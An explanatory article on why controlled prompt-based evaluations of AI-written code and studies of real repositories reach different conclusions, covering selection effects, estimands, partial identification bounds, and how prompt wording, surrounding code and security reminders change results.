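# Why controlled prompt-based evaluations of AI-written code can disagree with outcomes in real software repositories

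## Two ways to study code written by language models

Researchers study the quality of code written by language models in two main ways. In a controlled evaluation, they fix the prompts (the text a model receives), collect what the model writes, and grade all of it. In a repository study, they identify model-written code in real software projects and examine it along with its history. The two kinds of study often disagree, and either can produce the more favorable result.

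AI-written code looks less secure in laboratory studies than in real repositories, but more useful. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) found that about 40% of the programs they obtained from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, were vulnerable. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted fewer possible flaws in AI-written code than in comparable human code from the same projects (10.04 against 13.56 per thousand lines). The rates of high-risk flaws were about equal. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half.

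These results can all be right because the researchers took their code from different stages between a request and a finished program, and a lot happens to code between those stages.

### From request to repository

Suppose readers of an online newsletter want a way to unsubscribe. The newsletter's software is in a repository, which is a project's folder together with the revision history of every file in it. On GitHub, which hosts the projects used in much of this research, a reader or developer can request the unsubscribe feature by opening an issue, which is a suggestion, task or question about the project with its own discussion thread.

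When a developer uses a language model for a task, the contents of the prompt depend on the tool. With code completion, the developer types in an editor and the tool suggests what might come next. Pearce and colleagues report that Copilot in 2021 periodically uploaded some of the developer's lines and the cursor position, then returned several options, with the highest-scoring one as the default. The developer doesn't have to write a request, because comments, function names and the surrounding code serve as one. A coding agent, which is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, does more of the task. The agents that Kraishan (2026) studied in *Not All Agents Are Equal* can start from an issue, edit the repository, run its tests and submit the finished change under their own name.

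The model returns raw output, which is the code exactly as the model produced it. With code completion, most of what the developer does next leaves no trace in the repository. The developer may ignore the suggestion, choose the third option instead of the first, rewrite a line that puts the unchecked email address into a database command, or discard everything and start again. Once satisfied, the developer makes a commit, which saves the change to the project's history. According to GitHub's *Commits*, each commit has a unique identifier tied to the specific changes, their time and their author. Developers can credit the tool by adding it as a co-author, and some credit it in a code comment. If they do neither, the history shows an ordinary human commit. In all these cases, the committed code is accepted code, meaning code that a developer kept and committed, possibly after editing.

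In a shared project, a developer usually commits changes to a branch, a parallel version of the code, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add those changes to the main version. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes how collaborators can comment line by line and ask for changes, and how automated checks can run the project's tests. A maintainer, a person responsible for the project, usually decides whether to merge the pull request, which adds its changes to the project's code, or close it, which leaves the code as it was. A second person does not always review the changes before a merge. GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* states that anyone with write access to the repository can merge a pull request, and a lone developer can merge from the command line without opening one.

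After the merge, developers may revert the change (undo it with a new commit), repair it a week later, or replace it during unrelated work. Git, the program that keeps the history, has a "blame" function that shows who last modified each line and when. Researchers can use such records to calculate a line's survival, which is how long it stays unmodified after the merge.

### A controlled evaluation, step by step

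Pearce and colleagues started from the 2021 edition of MITRE's yearly list of the 25 most dangerous weakness types. The types come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. MITRE's *CWE List Version 4.20* has 944 entries. For example, CWE-787 is writing past the end of a block of memory, and CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which a program inserts a user's text directly into a database command, so a malicious user can add commands of their own.

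*Task and prompt.* For each of 18 weaknesses on that list, they prepared three scenarios, each with a short unfinished program in C or Python as the prompt. They designed each scenario so that a naive but working answer could contain the weakness. One is the unsubscribe function from the newsletter example, which removes an email address from a web application's database. Further scenarios varied the wording of a single SQL task or used a hardware design language, bringing the total to 89.

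A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so the researchers requested 25 answers for each scenario. They automatically repaired trivial errors such as a missing bracket, then discarded duplicates and programs that still would not compile. This left 1,689 programs across all scenarios, including 12 for the unsubscribe function.

The researchers did most of the grading with CodeQL, a static analyser (a program that inspects code without running it). Where CodeQL could not judge a weakness, they read the code themselves. They marked each program as vulnerable or not vulnerable, looking only for the weakness that the scenario was about, and did not check whether the program did what it was supposed to do. Of the 12 unsubscribe functions, 8 were vulnerable.

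A static analyser reports its findings as alerts. GitHub's *Code scanning alerts* explains that an alert points to a line of code and describes a problem there, usually with a severity level. Such tools often report problems that are not real, known as false positives, because they cannot determine with certainty how data moves through an application, according to *Static Code Analysis*, a guide from the security foundation OWASP. Not every alert is about security. The most common alerts in Mao and colleagues' sample, for both human and AI-written code, concerned unused or ineffective code.

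Other controlled evaluations grade whether code works, usually by running tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built one of these, *SWE-bench*, from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. They selected the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after the human fix, and kept a pull request as a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. After they also removed tasks that would not install or run, 2,294 remained.

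For each task, the model gets the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the codebase as it stood before the fix (438,000 lines on average). It must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, both hidden from the model while it works. The first set contains tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. The second contains regression tests, which passed both before and after the human fix and so show whether the model's patch has broken something else. A task is resolved only if every test passes, and a model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

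The best model in the 2023 paper resolved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026, the leading score was 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI had selected with help from software engineers. That month, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting the score because flawed tests rejected correct solutions and models had seen some of the answers in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later retracted that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

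### A repository study, step by step

In a repository study, the code already exists, and researchers must first find it. Mao and colleagues searched GitHub for comments in which programmers credit a tool, using 66 phrases like "by ChatGPT". The search and a first filter gave 44,616 files. Many of these were false matches, such as programs that only send questions to ChatGPT. The researchers then filtered the files with further rules, a classifier built on a language model, and some labelling by hand, which left 19,816 files.

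The next step is attribution, which means deciding which code in those files a model wrote and with which tool. A comment at the top of a file may cover the whole file, while a comment above one function probably covers only that function. Mao and colleagues wrote rules to settle the scope of each comment and called the result "likely AI-generated". A comment can't support a much stronger claim. Attribution was easier in Kraishan's study, because each of the 33,596 pull requests came with a label showing which of five commercial agents wrote it.

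Researchers also need to choose human code for comparison, because a raw count of alerts means little alone when projects differ in age and language. For each piece of AI-written code, Mao and colleagues looked for up to two pieces of human code of similar length, in the same language and from nearby folders in the same repository. They chose code from a stable period before the first sign of AI use in the project, to lower the chance that a model had written it too. Kraishan compared agent pull requests with 4,027 human ones from the same seven months, in repositories that had both kinds.

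The last step is measurement, which can include what happens to the code after it is committed. Mao and colleagues ran CodeQL, computed dozens of measures of structure and style, and counted the edits and fixes made in the 90 days after each commit. Kraishan searched the added lines for suspicious patterns and counted how many merged changes were reverted within 90 days.

### Where each study takes its sample

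Set against the path of the unsubscribe function, the studies fall at different stages.

| Stage | What researchers can observe | Studies that sample or measure here |
|---|---|---|
| Request and prompt | An issue, or unfinished code in an editor | Pearce and colleagues write their own prompts; Jimenez and colleagues take issues that a human has already resolved |
| Raw output | Everything the model wrote | Pearce and colleagues and Jimenez and colleagues grade it |
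| Rejection and editing | Usually nothing, unless the tool keeps a record | None of these studies |
| Commit | Accepted code | Mao and colleagues |
| Pull request | A proposed change, with its review | Kraishan; METR places raw output that passed the tests before maintainers |
| After the merge or commit | Fixes, reverts and later edits | Kraishan and Mao and colleagues, for 90 days |

The row with no studies in it matters most. Developers decide what to keep before committing code, and what they keep may not be representative of what the model wrote. If they tend to drop insecure suggestions, accepted code will look safer than raw output even though the model is the same. This is a selection effect, a difference between a sample and the whole caused by how the sample was chosen. Mao and colleagues state that they study code that someone has "selected, edited, and integrated".

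Coding agents make that decision partly visible to researchers. An agent can make its own commits and open its own pull request, so the first human judgement on the code may be the review. A rejected pull request normally stays on the site for anyone to read, whereas a completion that a developer ignored in 2021 never reached the repository. In Kraishan's data, 24,014 of the 33,596 agent pull requests were merged, and researchers can also study the other 9,582. They still can't see some of the filtering, because a user can abandon a run before any pull request exists.

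The tasks in controlled evaluations are also selected. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept 2,294, each of which had a written issue, a merged fix and accompanying tests. This excluded requests that nobody wrote down or that a project rejected.

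## What each kind of study estimates

An estimand is the quantity a study aims to measure. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article in the *American Sociological Review*, argues that researchers should define this quantity precisely, then link it to something they can observe, before turning to the data. "The share of AI-written code with security flaws" is too vague to be an estimand because it doesn't specify whose requests the code was written for, or whether to count the code a model wrote or the code a developer kept. Controlled evaluations and repository studies differ on both points.

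### The two target quantities

Both targets are averages, and a little notation makes the differences easier to see. Let T be a request, including any surrounding code that the model receives, and let C be the raw output for that request. F(C) is 1 if the code has the property of interest, such as a security flaw, and 0 if it doesn't. E stands for expectation, the average over a stated population. A controlled evaluation estimates

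E_test[ F(C) ]

which is the average of the property over raw output when T comes from the test's prompts. If 40 of every 100 outputs are flawed, it equals 0.40. The property can also be a good one: for SWE-bench, F(C) is 1 when a patch passes all the hidden tests.

A repository study estimates

E_use[ F(C′) | A = 1, R = 1 ]

where T comes from daily use and C′ is the code after the developer's edits. The vertical bar means "given that". A = 1 means that a developer accepted the output, and R = 1 means that researchers recognised the result as AI-written.

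The expressions differ in four places. E_test averages over prompts that researchers chose, while E_use averages over the requests developers make, weighted by how often they make them. F applies to raw code in E_test and to edited code in E_use. E_use also includes only code that developers accepted (A = 1) and that researchers can trace to a model (R = 1), though in practice labelling errors let in some human-written code.

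Real studies only approximate these formulas. For example, the 40% that Pearce and colleagues report is an average over only the distinct Copilot programs that compiled. The formulas also assume one model and one definition of a flaw, but Pearce and colleagues tested one tool in 2021, while Mao and colleagues searched for code from 11 tools, up to the end of 2025.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Developers send a model 1,000 requests, 100 of which are risky in the way that Pearce and colleagues' scenarios are, like the request for an unsubscribe function. The model writes flawed code for 40% of the risky requests and 5% of the other 900. Developers accept 40% of the flawed outputs and 60% of the sound ones. They repair half of the flaws in the code they accepted and add no new ones.

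| Code | Flawed | Sound | Total | Flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output, risky requests | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Raw output, other requests | 45 | 855 | 900 | 5% |
| All raw output | 85 | 915 | 1,000 | 8.5% |
| Accepted code before editing | 34 | 549 | 583 | 5.8% |
| Accepted code after editing | 17 | 566 | 583 | 2.9% |

A researcher who tests the model only on risky prompts reports 40%, while one who searches the repositories reports 2.9% for the same model, provided they recognise all the accepted code. The first figure is almost 14 times the second.

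### From test prompts to daily requests

The largest drop in the table, from 40% to 8.5%, comes from the mix of requests. Researchers can sometimes correct for the mix without collecting new output. Suppose half of a test's prompts are risky and half are ordinary, and the plain average is 22.5%. In daily use, 10% of requests are risky, so each risky result gets a weight of 10/50, or 0.2, and each ordinary result a weight of 90/50, or 1.8. The weighted average is 8.5%, the correct figure for daily use.

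*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) gives the general rule. In the notation used here,

E_use[ F(C) ] = E_test[ F(C) × w(T) ]

where w(T) is the probability of request T in daily use divided by its probability in the test. The rule works only if every request that can occur in daily use has some chance of appearing in the test. The test prompts must also be a fair stand-in for the real requests they represent. If real requests are vaguer than the tidy prompts in the same category, no set of weights will reveal what the model does with them.

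The test with only risky prompts fails the first condition. Such prompts make up a tenth of daily use and contribute 4 percentage points to the overall rate (10% of 40%). The rate for the other nine tenths is unknown, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 4%, if the model never errs on ordinary requests, to 94%, if it always does. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) calls for checking, before any reweighting, whether the target includes a kind of task with no results. If it does, the data don't determine the overall rate without further assumptions.

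Reweighting tasks may matter less for comparing models than for estimating a rate. Huang compared all 45 pairs of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified. In 39 pairs, the entries were too close to separate under a rule that required both statistical support and a gap of at least two percentage points. Five pairs had a stable winner, and only one pair's result depended on how the tasks were weighted. But reweighting can only shift emphasis among tasks already in the benchmark, all of which come from popular Python projects.

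### When acceptance changes the flaw rate

The drop from 8.5% to 5.8% comes from acceptance alone, and a short formula governs it. Write the flaw rate as odds, the number of flawed outputs against the number of sound ones. Then

odds among accepted code = odds among raw output × (acceptance rate of flawed code ÷ acceptance rate of sound code)

In the example, multiplying odds of 85 to 915 by 40/60 gives 34 to 549, a flaw rate of 5.8%. The change in odds depends only on the ratio of the two acceptance rates. If developers accepted a tenth as much code, 4% of the flawed and 6% of the sound, the flaw rate among accepted code would still be 5.8%. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that roughly 40% of agent-written code never reached a commit, but that discard rate alone isn't enough to work out how far selection shifts the flaw rate, or in which direction.

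Selection does not change the share of flawed code when acceptance is unrelated to the flaw. If developers accept 58.3% of both flawed and sound outputs, about 50 of the 583 accepted outputs are flawed, the same 8.5% as before selection. This could happen if developers choose on other grounds, such as speed or habit. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared accepted and rejected suggestions in 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to come after longer intervals and to go to developers and projects that had accepted more in the past. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites studies in which code quality did not explain why some of agents' pull requests were merged without comment.

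These findings make it plausible that acceptance filters out flaws only weakly, but they don't establish that acceptance is unrelated to flaws. A developer's history doesn't measure whether the code was sound. Acceptance can also depend on the kind of request, and that alone can change the flaw rate among accepted outputs. Suppose developers never notice flaws, but accept 80% of the output for ordinary requests and 30% for risky ones because they prefer to write sensitive code themselves. They would accept 750 outputs, 48 of them flawed, so the rate would fall to 6.4%.

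Selection raises the rate of flawed code when flawed code looks better than sound code. For example, an unsubscribe function that hides every error and always reports success may look more finished in a quick trial than one that stops with an error when an address is malformed. If developers accept 60% of flawed outputs and 40% of sound ones, 51 of the 417 accepted outputs are flawed, or 12.2%, which is a higher rate than in the model's output as a whole. Baumann and colleagues cite a user study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code and felt more confident about its security. That finding doesn't measure the two acceptance rates, but it is a reason not to assume that human judgement always lowers the rate of flawed code.

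### What accepted code can reveal about raw output

Inferring a model's behavior from accepted code is an example of what machine learning researchers call the selective labels problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes this as a problem in which the true outcome for a case is visible only if a decision-maker said yes. For example, a bank learns whether borrowers repay only if it lends to them. Similarly, researchers studying a repository can check code for flaws only if a developer kept it.

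Suppose a researcher knows that developers accepted 583 of 1,000 outputs and that 34 of those were flawed before editing. The raw flaw rate is a weighted average:

raw rate = (rate among accepted × share accepted) + (rate among discarded × share discarded)

The first product is 34/1,000, or 3.4%. The researcher knows that 41.7% of the outputs were discarded, but not how many of those were flawed. The raw flaw rate could therefore be anywhere from 3.4%, if all 417 discarded outputs were sound, to 45.1% (451/1,000), if all of them were flawed. The researcher can't tell from these data that the true rate is 8.5%.

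The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives such bounds for any survey with missing answers. The width of the range always equals the share of missing cases, here 41.7 percentage points. A million outputs with the same proportions would give the same range, because a larger sample also contains more missing cases. Economists use the term partial identification when the data and assumptions together narrow a quantity to a range but not to a single value.

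An old objection is that the extremes are unrealistic, since nobody believes that developers discarded 417 flawed outputs in a row. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), a study of HIV prevalence in Malawi, calls such bounds "too wide to be useful" for this reason and traces the complaint to the statistician William Cochran in 1953. The usual remedy is to add assumptions. Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends starting from the data alone and then reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range.

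In the example, if developers are no more likely to accept flawed code than sound code, the raw rate is at least the 5.8% seen among accepted outputs, so the range becomes 5.8% to 45.1%. If discarded outputs are also at most three times as likely to be flawed as accepted ones, the upper end falls to 10.7%. The strongest common assumption, that acceptance is unrelated to the flaw, gives a single answer of 5.8%, which is wrong here. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

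Adjusting for recorded facts such as language, length and project may not be enough either, because a developer who rejects a suggestion has often seen things that no log contains, such as a colleague's warning or a failed trial run. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only ranges of possible answers when decision-makers, such as judges, may know more than the record shows. To get a single answer, it assumes that selection is random among cases with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of case has some chance of selection. The second assumption fails if, for example, a team never accepts model-written code for storing passwords.

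Data from a second team can narrow the range with less guesswork. Suppose this team sends the same mix of requests to the same model but accepts 900 of 1,000 outputs, of which 70 are flawed. Its range is 7% to 17%. Both teams face the same raw rate, so that rate must lie in both ranges, and the more permissive team's data narrow the answer from 3.4–45.1% to 7–17%. Manski makes the same argument with doctors who choose different treatments for similar patients.

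Unlike this example, most repository studies, including Mao and colleagues', have no count of the outputs that developers discarded. If developers could have discarded nearly all outputs, the raw rate could be anywhere from nearly 0 to 100%. Editing adds more uncertainty. Suppose the researcher knows the total is 1,000 but sees only the edited code, with 17 flaws. Any of the 566 sound pieces might have been flawed before editing, so even if edits only remove flaws, the raw rate could be anywhere from 1.7% to 100%.

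For the same reason, accepted code is a poor basis for ranking models. Another model might have a raw flaw rate of 20% but more careful users, who accept 15% of its flawed outputs and 60% of its sound ones. Of 1,000 outputs, they would accept 30 flawed and 480 sound ones, so 5.9% of the accepted code would be flawed before editing. The two models would look the same in a repository, although one makes more than twice as many errors as the other.

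Code is an easier case than lending in one respect. Anyone who stored a discarded suggestion can check it for flaws, whereas a loan that a bank refused will never have a repayment record. Baumann and colleagues' session logs contain much of this discarded code, but they leave out sessions that nobody recorded. The researchers used a language model to rate the success of each logged session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. They calculate that if abandoned sessions missing from the logs made up 30% of all sessions and each deserved a zero, the average would be 51.2. If each deserved 100 instead, it would be 81.2.

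### Changing one thing at a time

Pearce and colleagues' study differs from Mao and colleagues' in both the prompts and the treatment of the output, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of either. A two-by-two table separates the two differences, but it needs two more kinds of study. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examines code that ChatGPT wrote in real conversations, before anyone had chosen or edited it. Perry and colleagues' user study is closer to the reverse, since the researchers set the tasks but participants decided what to keep. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) belongs in the remaining cell with Mao and colleagues' study. The percentages in the table come from the invented example and, where developers accepted the code, describe it after editing.

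| | Raw output | Accepted code |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial prompts | 40% (Pearce and colleagues) | 15.4% (Perry and colleagues) |
| Real prompts | 8.5% (*WildCode Revisited*) | 2.9% (Mao and colleagues; *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*) |

The 15.4% comes from applying the same acceptance and repair rates to the 100 outputs for risky prompts. Developers accept 16 flawed and 36 sound outputs, then repair 8 of the flawed ones, which leaves 8 flawed outputs among the 52 accepted. Within a column, only the prompts change, while within a row, only what developers do with the output changes. The difference along a row therefore measures the combined effect of selection and editing. Separating the two effects requires a record of the accepted code before anyone edited it.

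With all four cells, a researcher can also see that the causes interact. If the switch to real prompts comes first, it lowers the initial 40% by 31.5 percentage points, and selection and editing then remove another 5.6. In the other order, selection and editing remove 24.6 points and the switch to real prompts removes 12.5. Both accounts are correct, so a researcher who attributes most of the gap to the prompts needs to specify what was held fixed.

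The published studies don't yet fit cleanly into a table like this, because they cover different models and programming languages and test for flaws in different ways. *WildCode Revisited*, for instance, searches for text patterns, whereas Mao and colleagues use CodeQL. Some studies, such as SWE-bench with its real but heavily filtered issues, also don't fit into a single row.

### What "typical AI-written code" can mean

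According to *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, Lundberg and colleagues divide an estimand into two parts: a quantity for each unit and a population of units. The phrase "typical AI-written code" specifies neither. The unit could be an output, a committed line or a deployed program, and each suits a different reader.

The typical output is what a model returns for a request drawn at random from daily use. In the example, 8.5% of such outputs are flawed. This is the relevant rate for a developer deciding how closely to read the next suggestion, or for a company choosing between models. Controlled evaluations estimate it most closely when their prompts resemble real requests.

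Someone who maintains or audits a codebase cares more about the typical committed line. Counting lines instead of programs can change the result even if nobody discards or edits anything. Suppose a model contributes ten changes to a project. Nine are sound and have 20 lines each, and the tenth is flawed and has 820 lines. The typical change is sound, but 82% of the lines belong to the flawed one. Pearce and colleagues report a share of programs, while Mao and colleagues report alerts per thousand lines, so neither number converts directly into the other.

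Counting by line rather than by change can alter a study's conclusion as well as its percentages. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) return to their earlier study of 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. Within the same repository, agents' lines stayed unmodified longer than human lines when each pull request had equal weight. That advantage disappeared when each line had equal weight, because long pull requests then dominated the result.

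For the people who use software, the relevant unit is the deployed program, which can be likely to contain a flaw even when each change is unlikely to introduce one. If a program contains 50 accepted changes from the worked example, each with an independent 2.9% chance of a flaw, the chance that it contains at least one flaw is 77%. Some programs are also used far more than others. A flaw in a library that a million websites run matters more than the same flaw in an abandoned hobby project, but a count of repositories gives them equal weight. To estimate the risk to users, researchers would have to link code to records of downloads or installations, which a project's revision history doesn't contain.

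## How prompts and task choice change the result

Test prompts can differ from developers' requests in the information they give, their wording and the tasks they set. A developer who wants an unsubscribe feature might type only "add an unsubscribe link", or might add that the link should remove the address from every mailing list, which gives the model more information. The same request can be polite, curt or misspelled, which changes only its wording. Whoever builds a test decides whether tasks like this one, where the code could allow SQL injection, make up a tenth of the test or all of it.

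### What real requests leave out

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The requests came from SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection of recorded sessions. Kim and colleagues took the first request of each session if it asked the agent to fix a bug or create something new. They then removed more than half of these (871 of 1,589) as unusable, mostly because an agent or another tool had written the text.

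The researchers then used a language model to help sort the contents of every prompt by type. A bug report can contain the problem, the desired behavior, steps to reproduce the bug, details of the software environment, and other details such as links and dates. A feature request can contain the feature, the motivation for it, and other details. In 88% of the real requests, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems, the prompt gave only the problem or feature, sometimes with a few other details such as links or dates.

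The table shows how often each type of information appears, and how many percentage points four models lost when the researchers removed it.

| Information | Real requests | Benchmark problems | Average loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug: desired behavior | 5.4% | 73.5% | 8.0 |
| Bug: steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% | 1.8 for all three |
| Bug: environment | 3.3% | 25.9% | 1.8 for all three |
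| Bug: other details | 26.9% | 47.8% | 1.8 for all three |
| Feature: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% | 3.4 |

To measure those losses, Kim and colleagues needed the same task with different prompts. They found 403 benchmark problems for which they could supply every type of information, and dropped 22 after quality checks. They split each of the remaining 381 problem descriptions into its parts and rewrote it in the casual, imperative style of the real requests, leaving the code and hidden tests unchanged. As in the real requests, about three quarters of the prompts in the main test describe only the problem or feature, and the rest add other details. One prompt reads "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by the error message.

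All seven models resolved fewer tasks with the realistic prompts. The average drop was 6.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.0 for MiniMax M3 to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The other models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, MiMo V2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.7 Plus. The drop was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for feature requests (3.7 points).

Those losses combine the effects of missing information and casual style. To separate them, the researchers first changed only the style. On average, scores did not change for bug fixes and fell by 1.8 points for features, with no statistically significant change for any model. Nearly all the original loss on bug fixes came from leaving out the description of the desired behavior. The effect of leaving out the motivation is less certain, because one model lost 7.1 points without it and the other three lost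 between 1.8 and 2.8.

It makes sense that the desired behavior matters most. If the unsubscribe page crashes on a malformed address, an agent can often reproduce the crash by itself, but it can't find out whether the developer wants an error message, a silent refusal or an automatic correction. The hidden tests may accept only one of these. The original text of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks included a list of requirements describing the behavior the tests check. Some of the loss may therefore come from agents that chose a reasonable behavior that a real user might have accepted but the tests didn't.

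The study also gave each agent a single message with no follow-up, whereas a developer who sees the wrong behavior can say so in the next message. The 6.4 points were measured without that kind of correction. Kim and colleagues also didn't test the strongest coding models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which might be better at inferring what a developer wants.

*Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, was an earlier attempt to rewrite benchmark problems the way real users write. According to Kim and colleagues, its rewrites changed several properties of the prompt at once. This can show the total effect of realistic prompts, but it makes the cause hard to identify. Suppose a rewrite makes a bug report casual and also drops the desired behavior, and success falls by 8 points. The missing information could account for the whole loss, or it could have lowered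 success by 10 points while the casual tone raised it by 2. A developer wouldn't know whether to write more formally or to state the desired behavior. The 6.4-point average in *RealSWE* has the same ambiguity, and only the step-by-step removals, which cover four of the seven models, resolve it.

### When wording matters

Casual style had little effect on whether code worked, but other changes of wording may matter more, especially for security. Pearce and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on Copilot in 2021. They started from a shortened version of the unsubscribe prompt and made 16 variants, each with one change. Then they counted how many of the resulting programs allowed SQL injection. These are some of the results:

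| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Comment reworded, with the same meaning | 10 of 25 |
| "In a secure manner" added to the comment | 10 of 25 |
| Note added about a fixed SQL injection flaw | 12 of 25 |
| Misspelled words | 13 of 23 |
| Secure database function added above | 0 of 18 |
| Vulnerable database function added above | 17 of 18 |

With 25 programs per variant, a difference of four could easily be chance, so it would be a mistake to conclude that asking Copilot for secure code made its code less secure. The results in the last two rows are unlikely to be chance, since almost every program followed the example of the function above it.

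In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested wording on a much larger scale. They wrote prompt templates for eight tactics that people use to influence each other at work, including rational argument, ingratiation, offers of exchange and pressure. They collected about 180,000 answers from five models on two benchmarks, one of them SWE-bench Verified. Prompts that applied pressure, for example by stressing urgency, were associated with less correct and less secure code. The researchers think this may be because demanding language tends to accompany short, narrowly focused answers in the text that models learn from.

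This is compatible with the null result for casual style in *RealSWE*. "Fix the crash" and "The application crashes when the input is empty" differ in tone, but neither conveys a deadline. An evaluation with only calm, formal prompts could miss an effect that appears when developers are in a hurry.

### Surrounding code

The developer's message is only a small part of what a coding agent reads. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether today's agents copy nearby flaws as Copilot did. They removed the code at 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory-safety flaw had once existed, and told agents to write it again. Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check and one in which it didn't. The researchers then built the project and ran it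 on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower, on average, when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The developer's request was identical in both versions, so studying the request alone would not have revealed the cause.

The effect was smaller when agents didn't need the existing code for their task. In 96 further tasks, they wrote a new web application next to finished, unrelated ones. Compared with an empty project, having secure applications there raised the share of new applications that were both working and secure by 4.4 percentage points, and having insecure ones lowered it by 3.4. A test in an empty folder can therefore underestimate how well agents will do in a well-kept project and overestimate how well they will do in a neglected one. Telling agents to follow the project's existing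 style, a common instruction, widened the gap between results in secure and insecure projects.

### Reminders to write secure code

Developers could try to counter such influences by asking for secure code. In published results, the effect of asking ranges from slight harm to nearly doubling the share of secure solutions.

*Broken by Default* (2026) found one of the smaller effects: across five models and 50 prompts, explicit security instructions lowered the average vulnerability rate from 64.8% to 60.8%. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 68% to 70%, a difference of one vulnerable program. In *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, Flood (2026) added "write secure code" to prompts for nine models and scored the results with automated detectors. The security score rose from 55.9% to 61.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 55.3% to 59.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but fell for the other seven models.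 Flood works for IOActive, a security consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject.

Security reminders produced larger gains for most of the newer agents tested in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added one sentence to each of 450 tasks, asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of solutions that both worked and resisted attack rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol. It rose by about 16 percentage points for Qwen3.8-Max and 17 for GLM-5.3, but by only 1.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is stronger evidence than a count of suspicious patterns, because the researchers attacked the running programs and checked that they worked, so a model couldn't score well by leaving out the risky feature.

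Even with a general reminder to write secure code, more than half of the best model's solutions failed. The reminder helped most with flaws that have a standard defense, such as checking that a file path stays inside its folder. It helped little when safe behavior depended on a decision missing from the prompt, such as which data a page should withhold. Similarly, steps to reproduce a bug don't specify the desired behavior.

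More specific security advice doesn't always help much. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) included a general security reminder in all their main tests. When they also named the exact type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions from an agent based on Claude 4 Sonnet that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. The share that worked, whether secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 55.4%.

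A reminder can come from the system prompt instead of the developer. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives with each request. *SecureForge* (2026) describes a method of repeatedly improving one, using a static analyser to assess the results. The method reduced the rate of weaknesses by up to 48%. The improved instructions also raised the rate of code that was secure and passed its tests by up to 13.5% on real prompts not used in the process.

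These results make a typical flaw rate harder to estimate. Wu and colleagues treat requests that don't mention security as the normal case. If a third of developers' requests included the study's security reminder, GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate on the study's tasks would be about 32%, compared with 24.7% if none did. A company that puts such a reminder in its agents' standing instructions would also get different code from the same model, even if its developers typed the same requests.

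### Tests built around known flaws

Task choice can raise a flaw rate even if every prompt is realistic. Pearce and colleagues began with a list of weakness types, while later researchers often start from specific flaws that people have already introduced.

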